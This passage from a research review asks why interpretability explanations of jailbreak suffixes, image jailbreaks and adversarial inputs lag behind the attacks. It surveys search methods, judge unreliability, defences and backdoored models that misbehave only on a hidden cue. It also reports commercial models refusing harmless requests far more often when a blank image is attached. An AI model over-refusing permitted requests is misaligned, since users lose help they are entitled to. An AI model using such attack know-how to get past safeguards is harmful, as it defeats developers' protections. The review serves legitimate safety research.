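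Researchers can therefore score explanations of a model's weaknesses, at least when someone has planted the weakness. It is unclear whether a method that finds a planted fork could also explain a computed perturbation, and Casper and colleagues call their test a basic sanity check. The newer *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) instead tests whether interpretability methods can tell stable mathematical reasoning from brittle strategies that fail when a problem changes. In 2025, Lin and colleagues found no shared interpretability benchmark for multimodal models.

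One objection is that attacks on chat models no longer have a reliable score either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that, of 6,642 replies an automated judge had marked as harmful, human labelers considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. Four other automated judges did little better than chance, on average, at telling the harmful replies from the rest.

Those figures overstate the problem for ordinary tests. The collection leaves out every reply that the first judge recognised as safe, which removes most of the easy cases. It also includes an attack that makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request and keeps what a judge flags, so it is bound to collect the judge's mistakes. But ordinary comparisons can go wrong too. *Comparison requires valid measurement* cites a jailbreak that, according to one judge, succeeded on Claude Haiku 24% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time.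 A second judge put the rates at 64% and 36%, which reverses the order of the two models.

An unreliable judge makes attack research less trustworthy but doesn't slow it much. A suffix search lowers the loss on a target reply, and that loss is exact even if a judge later misscores the reply. Developers and researchers also have shared tests, including the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which compares a model's safety with and without an attack. People trying to explain a suffix have neither an exact quantity to improve nor a shared test.

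### Searching without a theory

Researchers can find attacks without knowing why they work. Greedy coordinate gradient uses a model's gradients and a target reply, and black-box attacks need only queries to the model. AI agents have also designed better methods of searching for attacks.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that theory matters to attackers. In their view, gradients are a poor guide for choosing the text of an attack, and people found stronger jailbreaks than automated searches did by using role-play, long conversations and persuasion. A person who writes such a jailbreak has at least a rough theory of how the model will respond. The jailbreak can work even if that theory is wrong in its details, but an explanation has to get the details right.

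Attacks came first because they are easy to search for, but that does not account for the years of delay in explaining them. Part of the delay might come from the number of token combinations to test, which doubles with each added token. A suffix of 20 tokens has 1,048,576 combinations. At 1,000 tests per second, checking them all takes about 17 minutes, while checking every combination of 40 tokens takes about 35 years.

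An attacker has far more possibilities to consider than someone explaining an attack. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible 20-token suffixes. The attacker can ignore nearly all of them because one success is enough, whereas an explanation of how the tokens in a suffix work together may depend on many combinations of those tokens.

Researchers can, however, get around the doubling by estimating Shapley values from a sample of combinations, and Qin and colleagues reproduced a model's outputs with only a few per cent of the possible interactions. The best account of suffixes avoided the problem by treating the suffix as a single block and tracing where its influence went. The doubling makes it hard to tell which tokens matter together, but it did not prevent progress in understanding what the suffix changes inside the model.

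### Closed models and small models

The evidence on adversarial suffixes and image jailbreaks comes mostly from open models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, because outsiders can't see a closed model's activations.

Even among open models, researchers have tended to choose weak ones. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a test on which guessing gives 25%. Better open models existed by then, and they suspect that engineering difficulty was part of the reason researchers didn't use them. Just running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU memory spread over several machines. They built a service that lets researchers run experiments remotely on shared copies of large models. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European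 version.

Finer-grained methods need still more compute. Barez and colleagues note that the replacement networks used for attribution graphs can take thousands of GPU-hours to train for a model of 9 billion parameters, which makes the method impractical for the largest models. Developers can study their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku, but nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

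Lack of access can't be the main cause of the lag. The longest gap in the table is for altered images, where researchers had complete access to the classifiers they were attacking and the networks were small by current standards. Wagle and colleagues also had full access to a language model, Llama 2-7B, but could not stop a jailbreak by switching off the features they had singled out.

*Pando* (2026) tests more directly whether access to a model's internals helps predict its behaviour, using models trained to follow a known rule. Most methods that used the models' internals predicted behaviour no better than questioning alone. When the models explained themselves honestly, questioning them worked at least as well as any internal method. Gradient scores reflected which inputs mattered to the decision, but many of the other methods mostly picked up what the task was about.

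Access and size matter more for whether an explanation applies to the models people use. Studies of LLaVA had found that even a blank image weakens refusal. But in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank image to 100 harmless requests on sensitive subjects, and three of the four commercial models they tested refused far more often.

| Model | Refused, text alone | Refused, with blank image |
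|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16% | 13% |

The blank image also reduced successful harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points. An account based on LLaVA, in which images push requests towards the harmless side, would predict an increase. Zhang and colleagues could not observe the activations of Claude or GPT-4o mini.

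The same effect appeared in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that refused 28 to 32 points more often with the blank image. Three other open models showed no such increase, and two of them refused less often with it. A small open model can therefore stand in for a commercial one, but only if it behaves the same way. A good next step would be to measure how far the image shifts Qwen3-VL-8B's activations along the refusal direction.

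### Borrowed tools and missing incentives

Explanations of image jailbreaks were further delayed because many of the tools for studying them came from research on text. Lin and colleagues (2025) trace the use of activation patching from language models in 2022 to vision-language models in 2023. They found that older methods usually needed only moderate changes to work on multimodal models, but that these models had fewer software tools and that extracting whole circuits from them was still an open problem. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports finding no earlier systematic study of how changes to an instruction affect the internal workings of models that control robots.

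But this delay seems to have been short, and the table shows similar gaps for suffixes and image jailbreaks. Early interpretability work also studied image models. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2014 that visualised what the layers of AlexNet had learned, and the study of circuits began in image classifiers in 2020. Altered images still went longest without a tested explanation, even though the early tools suited them.

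The role of incentives is harder to judge. Jain and colleagues found that earlier surveys mostly listed attacks and defences without explaining why the same kinds of attack kept recurring, and *ConceptGuard* (2025) remarks that few interpretability studies deal with safety vulnerabilities or lead to defences. This could be because the field rewards new attacks more than explanations of old ones, but it could equally well be because explanations are harder to produce. Comparing conference acceptance rates and funding for the two kinds of work would help separate these possibilities.

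### Defence without a mechanism

Explanation may also have lagged because defenders often manage without it. Adversarial training requires attacks to train on, but not a theory of why they work. A perplexity filter caught nearly every early adversarial suffix before anyone had studied how suffixes affected attention. Barez and colleagues ask whether mechanistic research would still be necessary if developers could guarantee safety by other means, and note that the field has not agreed. They also warn that spending money and effort on explanation could delay safeguards that would help sooner.

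There is no obvious reason to expect a defence built from examples of attacks to work on attacks unlike them. Rando and colleagues divide current defences for language models into training on known attacks, similar training on internal activations, separate detectors, and random changes to the input. None provides a security level that anyone can calculate, and the first tests of some of these defences overestimated how well they worked. Mu adds that the apparent benefit of a defence depends on the judge. Even for images, where adversarial training had a precise limit, protection fell sharply once the attacker exceeded it.

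A defence based on a mechanism could in principle cover every attack that uses that mechanism, and several such defences now exist. Weakening the attention that suffixes capture cut their success by more than half, and removing the jailbreak-related shift worked on several sets of image jailbreaks. *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes another defence for image inputs that uses shifts along the refusal direction. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) describes ASGuard, which finds the attention heads behind jailbreaks that change a request's tense, rescales their activations and then fine-tunes the model.

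It isn't yet clear from these defences that understanding an attack protects a model better than training on examples of it. Neither the suffix defence nor the image defence was tested against a thorough attack designed to beat it. Barez and colleagues warn that interventions on activations often work less well on inputs unlike those used to design them, a weakness that adversarial training shares. Publishing a mechanism also helps attackers, who can look for inputs that avoid it.

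The best reason to examine a model's internals is that behavioural tests can miss some faults. Barez and colleagues cite models trained to misbehave only when a hidden cue appears. Standard tests failed to reveal the behaviour, but researchers could detect it from the models' activations. A defender may therefore need some access to a model's internals, but not a full explanation of how the attack works.

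### What set triggers apart

The work on triggers is a rough natural experiment. The same researchers used the same kind of search on SNLI models and GPT-2, with much the same tools and full access to both, but explained only the SNLI results well. Neither access nor tools can therefore account for the difference.

For SNLI, researchers had a suspected cause that they could count and could test with no more effort than the attack took. For GPT-2, they had no such count to start from. The SNLI triggers were also single words, while the GPT-2 prefix had six tokens, so having to consider combinations of tokens may also have made the prefix harder to explain.

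Altered images fit the same pattern. The dispute moved forward when the mislabelling experiment turned a claim about faint patterns into a prediction about accuracy that any laboratory could check, as Crawford and colleagues later did. The lack of an easy, agreed test for explanations is therefore the best supported of the proposed causes. Researchers can also search for attacks without a theory, which lets attacks appear first and adds to the delay. Limited access explains less of the delay, but it is the main reason to doubt that the existing explanations hold for the largest closed models. The evidence for the other causes is weaker. Borrowed tools seem to have delayed work by about a year, researchers found ways around the doubling of combinations, and nobody has measured the incentives.
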